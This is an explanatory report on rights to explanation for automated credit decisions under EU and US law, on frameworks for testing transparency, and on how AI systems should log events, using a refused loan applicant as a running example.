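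A lender explaining what it "actually applied" cannot give a plausible reason that played no part in the score. In ISO/IEC's terms, the person has a right to a rationale, not just a justification. A lender with an opaque model therefore needs an explanation method that is faithful to the model, but the judgment contains no test for faithfulness.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumers' federation, also concludes from the ruling that the explanation must be detailed enough for people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. By that standard, a letter that mentions "payment history" but omits the number of missed payments would be insufficient.

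The GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rules therefore still cover a refusal if the loan officer simply follows the model's recommendation. If the officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the right to know the logic behind the decision may not apply.

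### When the explanation is a trade secret

A scoring company sells its method, which competitors could copy if it were published. EU law protects such information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to the preamble to the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them must not lead to a refusal of all information. Austrian law gave companies more protection by excluding access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

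The Court of Justice rejected such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests in each case, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The same procedure applies where an answer would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have. Diogo Antunes of the intellectual property firm Inventa concludes in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (2025) that laws and practices that automatically protect trade secrets from disclosure need revision.

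In most cases the conflict is probably smaller than companies make it sound. An explanation that an ordinary applicant can follow rarely contains the formula, and a competitor gains little from learning that missed payments lower a credit score. The drawback is that the agency's answer is harder to verify. The expert wanted CK to be able to check it herself, but under the Court's procedure the authority or court may be the only outsider that sees enough to do so, and only if somebody brings the matter before it. Distrust was reasonable in this case because the Vienna court suspected that the agency's information did not match its actual assessment. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision of 2019 and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

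### What Article 86 adds

*Article 86* of the AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". The right covers significant decisions based on the output of Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, if the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

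AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in a commentary that the new right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect given the GDPR. But BEUC considers the right central to enforcement, and thinks "meaningful" should mean the same as in the CJEU's ruling. Article 86 is likely to matter most where a human takes a real part in the decision, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

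BEUC also wants explanations to show whether the deployer broke the Act, for instance by using biased data or leaving the system without effective oversight. That would make it easier to complain to the authorities, but a provision about the "main elements" of one decision does not clearly require it. BEUC's more modest proposals are that deployers explain decisions without waiting for a request, and that they give reasons within a short deadline when they refuse to explain.

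It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment did not postpone it, and *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual that Austria's social affairs ministry published before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. But the right exists only against users of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The most plausible reading is that the right is in force but does not yet cover any system. Even after December 2027, the right may not cover older systems, because the exemption for unchanged designs applies to the whole Act, not just the provider's design duties.

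### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

In the United States, a lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, must send the applicant a notice with the specific reasons or say how to obtain them. This requirement long predates modern AI. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, an article on the news site PYMNTS, describes as the operational rulebook for that law.

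A lender must give the principal reasons, and cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. If it used a scoring system, it must name factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason because the connection with creditworthiness looks odd. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "number of missed payments" would be enough.

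The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and then name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. These two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Both are simple with a scorecard that assigns points to each factor. A neural network doesn't assign such points, so lenders that use one need an explanation module before they can fill in the notice.

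The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, amended the regulation in April 2026. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none to adverse action notices. The amendment still reduces what applicants can do with the reasons they receive in those notices. According to the law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it eliminates the "effects test", which addressed neutral criteria that disadvantage a protected group. If applicants learn from a notice that their district lowered their score, they can no longer challenge the use of district under Regulation B solely because it disadvantages a protected group.

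### State laws for the largest models

California and New York have passed disclosure laws that address catastrophic risks from *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose models. One such risk is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.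 The developer therefore makes the first decision about secrecy, unlike in the European procedure for claims under the GDPR.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model, particularly since the state amended it in 2026, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as subjects common to all three laws.

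Federal law may yet displace these state laws, though Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September. That month, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that all three states let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards. In June, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported on a bipartisan House draft that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. President Trump has also warned states against regulating AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were increasingly doing so.

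These laws apply to developers of frontier models and cover the risks those models pose to society. A small credit model falls far below the threshold, so an applicant who is refused credit cannot demand anything under them.

### What the refused applicant could demand

In December 2026, the applicant's four questions would get these answers, assuming that the European lender relied on the score and the American lender used a credit report:

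| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Did an automated system decide? | The lender must disclose this when it obtains the data, and again on request | No general federal right to know |
| What counted against the application? | The procedure and principles that the lender applied to the applicant's data | The specific principal reasons |
| Are the three missed payments correct? | A copy of the personal data, and correction of errors | A free copy of the credit report, and a right to dispute errors |
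| What would have to change to reach 50? | Possibly, since this is one form of explanation that the Court accepts | No right to this information |

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives European credit applicants a further right when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, put their own view to the lender and request a review of the decision. This applies even if a loan officer is involved, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Article 86 may therefore add little for ordinary consumer loans.

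Suppose again that two of the three missed payments belong to someone with the same name. In the EU, the applicant could get the data, have the record corrected and ask a person at the lender to review the application. In the US, an applicant whose notice mentions missed payments could check the credit report and dispute the error, which the credit agency would have to investigate. The lender would not have to reconsider the application, so the applicant might need to apply again.

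Neither applicant could demand the logs, the technical documentation or the instructions for use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the European applicant could complain to the market surveillance authority, which can inspect these records. The American applicant might obtain some of them through a lawsuit, if a court ordered the lender to produce them.

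## How can a transparency requirement be made testable?

A requirement is testable if two assessors who examine the same system independently would usually reach the same verdict. They need to know what to measure, whom or what to test, and which result counts as a pass. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer to interpret its output, but it specifies none of these. A lender and its software provider could disagree in good faith about whether a score of 40 with a one-line reason is sufficient.

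Attempts to make the transparency requirement concrete have taken three forms. ISO/IEC lists the information an organisation can disclose, the engineering association IEEE grades transparency in levels, and the Fraunhofer catalogue bases its tests on how much transparency a system needs.

### What "sufficiently" leaves open

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that the Act lists the topics a provider's instructions must cover but doesn't specify the level of detail. A provider could describe its test data in one sentence or in forty pages. A threshold for interpretability is just as hard to set, because interpretability depends on the audience and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it.

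Requiring a readable type of model, such as a small decision tree, is an unreliable substitute for testing whether people understand the model. An assessor could check the model's type in minutes, but Schnurr cites research suggesting that some readable models help people anticipate outputs less well than opaque ones do.

Schnurr proposes sorting the required information into three categories: what the system can and cannot do, what risks and circumstances may impair it, and what helps people interpret its outputs. Information in the first category would usually be enough for interpretation too. Providers would need readable models or post hoc explanations only where an analysis of a particular field, such as credit, showed that nothing else would control the risk. This reading would save providers a good deal of work. The think tank CERRE ran the project, and Amazon and Microsoft were among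 the companies that gave it support or input. The reading also fits the loan case poorly, because general information about the model does not explain this applicant's 40.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expects more in its non-binding guide to Article 13. The guide lists twelve measures, such as adapting the language to each audience, and 32 documents that can serve as evidence. One of its examples, a system that decides which families receive financial aid, resembles the loan case. The officials in charge should be able to see the system's overall criteria, compare its decisions on similar families, and examine each decision individually. A refused family should learn why it was refused and under what conditions it would have received the aid.

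A provider that followed Schnurr might therefore sell the lender a system that does not explain individual scores, while one that followed AESIA would sell a system that explains every score. Under AESIA's even stricter definition of transparency, everyone who creates or interacts with the system should be able to understand it fully. Few neural networks could meet that standard, and AESIA concedes that current tools make black boxes only partly transparent.

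AESIA's guide asks for numbers in one place, where it says providers should set minimum values for metrics such as accuracy, below which someone has to retrain the system or even stop it. But it sets no minimum for how many officials or families must understand an explanation, so an assessor could tick off all 32 documents without learning whether anyone had understood an explanation.

### A list of what to disclose

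ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), sorts the information people may need into four levels. The last two columns of this table apply these levels to the loan case.

| Level | Items in the standard include | The lender might disclose | Mainly useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | What refusals mean for people who cannot borrow elsewhere | Regulator, public |
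| System | Intended purposes, precluded uses, limitations, logging | That the score is meant for consumer loans and not for mortgages | Loan officer, auditor |
| Model | Type of technology, features, method of building the model, correctness | That the model uses income, debt ratio and missed payments | Developer, auditor |
| Dataset | Provenance, biases, preparation, maintenance | That the repayment records cover only people who received a loan | Developer, regulator |

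ISO/IEC also links the items to the objectives of different audiences. For example, a customer may want to know whether a system suits their situation, while an auditor may want to know whether it meets the requirements that apply to it.

With such a list, an assessor can ask specific questions, such as whether the lender disclosed where its data came from, instead of the vague question of whether people received "relevant information". The levels also make it harder for the lender to answer a question about the whole system, such as where it set its cut-off, with facts about the model alone.

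The list provides shared terms, but it does not specify how much detail each entry needs. ISO/IEC intends it to help organisations identify what people need to know, and to serve as a basis for standards specific to particular industries, technologies or regions. Until a standard for credit scoring specifies the detail required, a lender could meet a requirement to state provenance with either "records of past customers" or a full account of how it selected those records.

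### Levels for each audience

IEEE 7001-2021 applies to autonomous systems of all kinds, from robots to software that recommends loans. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which was meant to make transparency measurable. The draft sets a scale from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level is defined by a property of the system or its documentation, and the assessor decides whether that property is demonstrably present. Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) published the final text as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Its levels run from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to the IEEE Standards Association's summary, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

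The draft's levels for robots looked like this for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
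| 3 | A function that explains what the robot has just done | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, while a designer may offer users the simulation without the manual.

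Winfield and colleagues apply the scale to an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual and an interactive guide, and level 1 for the public because it announces itself as a robot. It reaches level 2 for the other three groups. In a second example, a company uses the scale to specify a hospital cleaning robot before designing it. The company chooses level 3 for accident investigators and writes that a higher level is unnecessary because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. An assessor can dispute that reason, which would be difficult if the company had left out the higher levels without explanation.

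In the loan case, a button that shows the officer why the applicant scored 40 would correspond to level 3 for users. A calculator that shows what the score would be if the applicant had missed two payments instead of three would correspond to level 4.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a lender could comply by supplying only a manual. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and they want organisations to report the level reached for each group. The scale doesn't determine which level a system needs, so Winfield and colleagues refer designers to a separate assessment of ethical risks.

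The yes-or-no test makes the scale easy to apply, but it shows only whether a function exists. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the recipient. An assessor can see within seconds that a "why" button exists, but would need much longer to find out whether its answers are honest. In 2021 the drafters considered levels 3 and 4 for users beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now give fluent answers to the questions at both levels, whether or not the answers are true, so the presence of the function is weaker evidence of transparency than it was then.

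### Starting from the need

In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues first rate the need for transparency by the harm that a lack of it could cause. The need is *high* if, without transparency, people could not use the system safely or responsibly, or could do so only at unreasonable expense, or if the lack of transparency would break the law. It is *medium* if the system would only become less useful and take more time or money to run, and *low* if a lack of transparency would make little or no difference.

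The catalogue's example of a high need is a system for medical diagnosis. A doctor who cannot tell why the system reports a disease can hardly take responsibility for acting on it. Its examples of a medium need include a company's system for handling customers' credit queries, because without an explanation staff would find it harder to satisfactorily answer a customer who asked for reasons. However, a loan refusal should count as a high need under the catalogue's own definition. The German original appeared in 2021, before the CJEU's 2025 ruling made clear that a lender in the EU breaks the law if it cannot explain an automated refusal.

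A medium or high rating leads to an examination of four risk areas:

- *Users and affected persons*: whether loan officers and applicants can follow the explanations meant for them.
- *Experts*: whether specialists can check the model's logic and find its weaknesses.
- *Auditability*: whether somebody can later trace or reproduce the score of 40 from archived data and a saved version of the model.
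- *Control of dynamics*: whether all this remains true when the model, the law or the users' needs change.

In each area, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives, and turns those objectives into criteria. The developer then takes measures to meet the criteria and writes an overall assessment that records any shortfall. Finally, someone has to judge whether the remaining risks are negligible, acceptable or unacceptable.

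The criteria for users come closer to a test than anything in the ISO/IEC list or the IEEE scale. Under these criteria, a significant proportion of test persons, who should be about as qualified as the expected audience, should confirm that the explanations are clear. So a provider could not test an explanation for loan officers on its own statisticians. But "significant proportion" is as vague as "sufficiently", and people who call an explanation clear may still have misunderstood it. Only three of the eight measures in this area involve a test, and the other five consist of documentation.

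The catalogue's example of a *low* need is a door that uses face recognition to decide who may enter. If it makes a mistake, an expert would gain nothing from learning which facial features caused the error, because a human supervisor can look at the person. This is convincing when an employee is locked outside, but much less so when the door has let in an intruder, because no supervisor looks and nobody complains. An investigator would then need the record of the entry and the version of the model that allowed it.

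These records fall under auditability, one of the four areas that a low rating allows the developer to skip. The same problem arises if the door fails to open for one group of employees more often than for others. A guard who corrects each mistake by eye may never notice the pattern. The catalogue examines fairness and reliability separately, so those tests would still apply, but it places the archive of data, model versions and outputs under transparency. Rating each area separately would solve the problem, because the door could then have a low need for explanations and at least a medium need for auditability.

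### What a checklist cannot show

*Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviews 28 studies that propose or apply a method for evaluating transparency. Checklists were the most common method, used in nine studies. Five studies used qualitative assessments, four examined the output of explanation methods, and four used surveys. Only six of the 28 studies produced an index, a score or a rating.

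Six of the 28 studies included stakeholders' views, and four explicitly linked their criteria to legal texts. Most evaluated a system at a single point in time. These counts give only a rough picture of the field, because Karanxha and Ofem stopped searching after ten irrelevant results in a row and looked at 542 of more than 59,000 hits.

Checklists are popular because they take little effort, work for almost any system, and catch omissions. They are enough to test some duties, such as the duty to include the provider's contact details in the instructions.

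A tick on a checklist is much less informative when the duty concerns understanding. A provider can answer yes to "Does the system explain its scores to loan officers?" if the explanation is clear, but also if no officer ever reads it or if it names the wrong factor. The answer may also become outdated when the lender retrains the model. A lender can't choose between two products by counting ticks either, because two systems that each score 18 out of 20 may be missing entirely different items.

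Replacing checklist ticks with numerical scores does not necessarily make a requirement more testable. Karanxha and Ofem describe an index that scores documentation by its quantity, freshness and accuracy, but the result still depends on the reviewers' judgement. A long, recent and accurate manual could score well even if loan officers could not use it.

### A requirement for the loan officer

To test understanding directly, the provider has to give people a task. Someone who can interpret the lender's scores should be able to predict how a change in the application would affect a score. This ability is also the goal of AESIA's advice on refusals and the IEEE's level 4 for users. The duty in Article 13 could then become the following requirement, in which all the numbers are invented because neither the Act nor any of the three frameworks prescribes them.

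| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Duty | The deployer can interpret the system's output |
| Requirement | A loan officer who sees an application, its score and any explanation can tell whether a given change to one input would move the score across the cut-off of 50 |
| Measure | The number of correct answers for 20 applications, checked by running the model on each changed application |
| Test group | 30 loan officers with the usual training who had no part in developing the system |
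| Pass mark | At least 24 of the 30 officers give at least 16 correct answers |
| Repetition | After each retraining, and at least once a year |

One question might be whether the applicant who scored 40 would have reached 50 with two missed payments instead of three. The correct answer should be "yes" for half of the applications and "no" for the rest, so that an officer who guessed every time would get at least 16 answers right only about once in 170 attempts. Some of the changes should help the applicant but not enough to reach 50, because any officer can guess that fewer missed payments are better.

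The model determines the correct answers, and the officers' opinion of the explanation does not count. An explanation that sounds good but is false should therefore lead them to make mistakes. If it gave the debt ratio as the main reason when the missed payments mattered most, they would expect the wrong changes to succeed. This test checks faithfulness only indirectly, and researchers have developed separate measures of it.

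The requirement also lets the provider choose the technology, with or without an explanation module. To measure how much such a module contributes, the provider could give the same questions to a second group of officers who see only the application and the score.

A group of 30 is rather small. If only 70% of all loan officers could reach 16 correct answers, such a group would still pass about one time in six. If the test instead required 80 out of 100 officers to succeed, the group would pass about one time in sixty. The larger test costs more, and a small provider might reasonably object to repeating it after every retraining.

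The pass mark is the hardest decision because it depends on how much misunderstanding is tolerable, which statistics alone cannot determine. A provider that sets its own mark has a reason to choose one that its product already meets. Schnurr's proposal for guidance in each field would help, since a common standard for credit scoring could set the same test and mark for every provider. Schnurr also wants standard test data to change over time so that providers cannot tailor their systems to it. The 20 applications would need to change for the same reason.

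Passing this test would show that officers can interpret the scores, but under Article 13 they are also expected to use them appropriately. An officer might predict every change correctly and still follow every recommendation the model makes. To test for appropriate use, the lender would need a second requirement and would have to count how often officers set the score aside on applications where the model is known to be unreliable.

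## What should an AI system log, and what can the logs show?

Nobody can count how often loan officers override a score unless the lender's system records what they do. A log is a series of entries about events in a system. People can use it to reconstruct those events months later. For the refused loan, the log could show which model produced the score of 40, which data the model used, and what the officer did next.

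Two draft standards describe how to build such a log. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of standard 24970, covers logging techniques for all AI systems. CEN/CENELEC's prEN 18229-1 refers to it and adds the requirements of the EU AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division of labour follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European bodies to avoid developing the same standard twice. Only the European standard gives providers a legal advantage, because authorities will presume that a system built to it meets the matching duty in the Act.

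Neither standard appears to be final. According to Smith, by June 2026 the international one had reached its last draft stage and the European one had just gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists standard 24970 with a 2026 date but offers only the December 2025 draft. The European catalogue gives May and June 2027 as the publication dates for prEN 18229-1 and the European edition of 24970.

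### From an event to an entry

CEN/CENELEC defines an event as a change of state or of a particular set of circumstances. For example, an event occurs when an application arrives, the model's accuracy falls, or someone installs a new version. The definition also includes an expected change that does not occur. If the credit agency delivers new payment records at six every morning and one day sends none, the missing delivery is an event. It doesn't trigger any program that could report it, so the developers have to add a timer that raises an alarm when the records don't arrive on schedule.

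A trigger is the condition that makes the system write an entry. ISO/IEC groups triggers by where they come from:

| Origin | Triggers include | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | An officer submits an application for scoring |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift (a gradual loss of fit between model and data) | A monitoring program finds that the average score has fallen from 60 to 55 in a month |
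| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | An officer grants a loan that the model advised against |

The refusal would fall under operation, as the outcome of a user's request. A developer who logged only errors and alarms would have no record of it, because the software worked as intended.

A trigger activates the logging component, which is either part of the AI system or a separate service linked to it. Code inside the scoring program captures the data, converts them into a standard format and sends them to storage. ISO/IEC lets developers choose between a simple recorder and a chain of services on several machines. A separate service is usually better for evidence, because the log may survive a crash or break-in that disables the scoring program.

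A typical log entry contains the time, an identifier for the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data themselves, and a severity level. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German engineering association's summary of the draft standard, lists what the draft also requires for errors: the failed operation, any retries, the fallback the system used, and whether it notified a user. Suppose the credit agency's server does not respond, and the lender's system tries twice more and then falls back on last month's payment records. Without an entry about the fallback, someone reading the log could not tell that the score was based on those older records.

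Even a small timestamp error can make a log misleading. ISO/IEC asks for timestamps as accurate as the type of event requires, a way to determine the time zone and, where feasible, entries in the same order as the events. Suppose the lender raised its cut-off from 35 to 50 at noon and the system refused the applicant one second later. If the system's clock were two seconds behind, the log would date the refusal before the change, when the applicant's score of 40 was still enough.

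Once the entry is stored, the lender needs rules on who may read, write or delete it. According to VDE, the draft reserves long-term storage for logs that the law or a regulator requires, and these must have secure backups. Outsiders, such as an auditor, may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will keep the logs secure and confidential and delete them when they no longer need them.

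Finally, people have to be able to understand the log. A format that suits a monitoring program may be useless to a loan officer or a judge, and ISO/IEC notes that the value of logs depends on whether an organisation has the tools and skill to interpret them. A lender that stores millions of entries but has nobody who can find the one about a particular applicant has met a duty to record without becoming much more transparent.

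### How much to record

CEN/CENELEC's draft repeats the purposes that Article 12 of the AI Act sets for logs, which are to spot risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. The Act sets a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification. According to VDE, these entries are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

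The provider of a credit-scoring system has to derive its own list of what to log from the harm the system could do. Under the CEN/CENELEC draft, the provider examines each hazardous situation it has identified and sets an appropriate level of traceability. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected is unaware of it.

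That rule could matter a good deal for lending. Discrimination against one group may become visible only after a year or more of refusals, and by then some applicants will have lost a home they could have bought. A provider that considered such a loss irreversible would need to plan to store logs for much longer than the legal minimum of six months, while one that saw a refusal as a nuisance the applicant could fix by going to another bank might settle for six months. The draft requires the provider to make this judgment, but the provider also has a financial interest in choosing the shorter period.

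ISO/IEC likewise requires the developer to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones it should log. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for these decisions and specify how often the system logs, how accurate its timestamps are, and what it does when the log's memory is full. An assessor can at least check whether the documentation includes this information and whether the system behaves as described.

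The usual argument against logging everything is the volume of data. ETSI warns that an AI system can make decisions so fast that keeping a detailed and secure record of each would overload it. It asks instead that the rationale for a decision be clear and that the documentation state which events the system logs. The severity of the problem depends on the system. A lender that processes 2,000 applications a day and logs two kilobytes for each would generate about 1.5 gigabytes a year. A camera that takes 25 one-megabyte images a second produces more than two terabytes a day. Storage cost is hardly a reason for the lender to log less, but the camera's operator has to select what to keep.

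Logging only a sample serves some purposes but not others. If the lender logged one application in a hundred, it would still notice that the average score was falling, but it would probably have no entry for this applicant. For streams of data, a varying rate can be more useful, and ISO/IEC gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack.

Logging selectively also has a drawback that appears only later. ISO/IEC concedes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that what matters may change afterwards. For example, the faulty data feed counts missed payments twice for customers who have changed banks. Someone who suspects this fault in December can test it on past refusals only if the log holds the individual payment records, or a reference to them. If it holds only the total, the lender can start recording more, as implied by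 CEN/CENELEC's requirement to keep reassessing which events to log, but this will not help the people it has already refused. Keeping all the raw input would be safest, but it conflicts most sharply with privacy.

### The refusal as a log entry

ETSI asks for enough content to identify what triggered the event. An entry should include the time and its basis, the versions of the software, the hardware, and the data together with their supply chain. ETSI also wants it to be clear who is liable for resolving the event's consequences. An invented entry for the refused loan could combine these fields with those from the ISO/IEC draft:

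| Field | Content | What someone could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Whether entries are missing from the sequence |
| Time | 17 November 2026; score at 10:42:07, decision at 10:49:30 (UTC) | Which rules applied; how long the officer took |
| Source and trigger | Scoring service, server 3; request by an officer | Where the entry came from and why it exists |
| Use | Consumer loan, €8,000 | Whether the use was within the intended purpose |
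| Model version | 4.2.1 | Whether this was the approved version |
| Input reference | Snapshot 7719 of the application | Which income, debt ratio and missed payments the model received |
| Data source | Credit agency, record retrieved at 10:41:55 | Whether the payment record was current, and where an error came from |
| Output | Score of 40 | Whether the model gives the same score again |
| Cut-off | 50, from version 12 of the lending policy | Whether the lender applied its own rule |
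| Human action | Officer 118 confirmed the refusal | Whether people ever overrule the model |
| Responsible for errors | Credit systems team | Who has to correct a mistake |

Two of these fields, the version number and the purpose of the loan, serve CEN/CENELEC's narrower definition of traceability, which concerns the version placed on the market and its intended purpose. An investigator needs to know what the loan was for because a score designed for consumer loans would be out of place in a mortgage decision. A developer who thought only about debugging might easily leave out the loan's purpose.

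The lender would do better to log the score and the officer's decision as separate entries, linked by the application's number. The score would then be on record even if the officer never made a decision. ISO/IEC requires logging functions to support such links between events where they are technically feasible and needed to manage a risk.

The entry records what happened but not the reason for the score of 40. An investigator who also has the snapshot and a saved copy of version 4.2.1 can look for the reason later by rerunning the model. The same inputs should give 40 again. Changing the missed payments from three to one might give 54, which would show that the missed payments made the difference between refusal and approval. The lender could also log a reason computed on the day, but that reason could be false even though the logged score is accurate.

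The entry also doesn't show that its contents are correct. If two of the three missed payments belong to another person with the same name, the log still lists all three. An investigator can use the data source field to find out whose records to compare with the entry. The log also doesn't show whether the officer spent the seven minutes reviewing the file carefully or doing something else.

### How chained hashes expose a later change

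A log is poor evidence if the lender can secretly rewrite it after a complaint. Hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short value called a hash, offer some protection. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find different data with the same hash. ETSI recommends hash checks so that recipients of data can notice unauthorised changes.

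In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

Here h_i is the hash stored with entry i, and H is the hash function. In a toy version, each entry is a single score, H gives the last two digits of 7 × score + 3 × previous hash, and the starting hash is 0. The applicant's score of 40 is the second entry. Someone later changes it to 30 to make the refusal look more clear-cut.

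| Entry | Score | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 40, changed to 30 | 82 | 12 |
| 3 | 71 | 43 | 33 |

An auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 12 for the second entry, where the log has 82. If the forger also changed the 82 to 12, the mismatch moves to the third entry, which should now have 33 but has 43. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every hash up to the end of the log. Deleting the second entry would break the chain in the same way.

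However, anyone who can write to the log can quickly recompute the whole chain, because the hash function is public. The lender therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere a forger cannot reach, for instance by sending it to an outside auditor every evening. If someone then rewrites the chain, its final hash will differ from the auditor's copy. Entries made since the last hash was sent can still be forged, so a lender that sends it once a month leaves up to a month of entries exposed. The check also does not show who changed an entry or what it originally contained, and the auditor needs a backup to recover the original.

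CEN/CENELEC's draft defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". A hash chain guarantees less, because it protects entries only once they have joined the chain. If the scoring program sent the wrong version number to the log, the chain preserves the wrong number. The chain also contains no gap if an officer refused someone by telephone without using the system, or if an administrator switched off the logging component for an hour, because the next entry follows the last recorded one.

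An auditor needs a second source to find such omissions. The auditor can compare the number of refusal letters with the number of refusals in the log, or check the log against the lender's accounts and telephone records. The logging component can also write an entry every minute, so that an hour without entries stands out. The ISO/IEC draft has a clause on monitoring the logging component itself. None of this helps if the same person controls the log, the letters and the telephone records, which is a reason to have different people control them.

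### Personal data in the log

The snapshot that makes the refusal reproducible contains the applicant's income, debts and payment history. At 2,000 applications a day, the lender builds up a large collection of sensitive financial data that thieves could steal and its own marketing department might be tempted to use. Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it, whereas an investigator would like them to keep everything.

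Separating logged data by purpose removes part of the conflict between logging and privacy. ISO/IEC requires organisations to protect logged information according to the purposes for which different people use it. A developer looking for a software fault needs the error code and the model version but rarely a name. A team monitoring drift can work with scores alone. Only someone handling a complaint needs to see the full file, and the system can record each time they open it.

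De-identification goes further by removing the link between data and person. It works well for statistics but badly for complaints, because nobody can find a particular applicant's entry. The lender can instead replace names with codes and secure the list that matches codes to names. The log still contains personal data, but a thief who copies it learns less. Checks for discrimination create another difficulty, because they require recording the group each applicant belongs to, which may be the most sensitive item in the log.

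Hash chains make it harder to delete data. If the applicant's income were stored in the log entry, erasing it would break the chain and look like tampering. The sample entry avoids this by containing only a reference to the snapshot. The lender can also include a hash of the snapshot in the entry to show later that the snapshot has not changed. When the retention period ends, the lender can delete the snapshot without breaking the chain.

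Even a hash can reveal the data. With 100 possible income bands, 101 values for the debt ratio and 21 for missed payments, there are only 212,100 possible combinations. A computer can hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each snapshot before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the snapshot. Nobody can then recover the data by guessing, but this also prevents anyone from reproducing the score. The lender therefore has to choose a deletion date that also determines how long a refused applicant has to prove a mistake.

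Logs also expose employees to monitoring. A manager can use the records that show a regulator whether officers overrule the model to see how many minutes each officer spends on a file. Officers who know this may work faster, or may stop overruling the model if they are questioned about every exception. A lender that wants to measure human oversight has good reason to restrict who can see each officer's figures.

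### What the log of an agent must add

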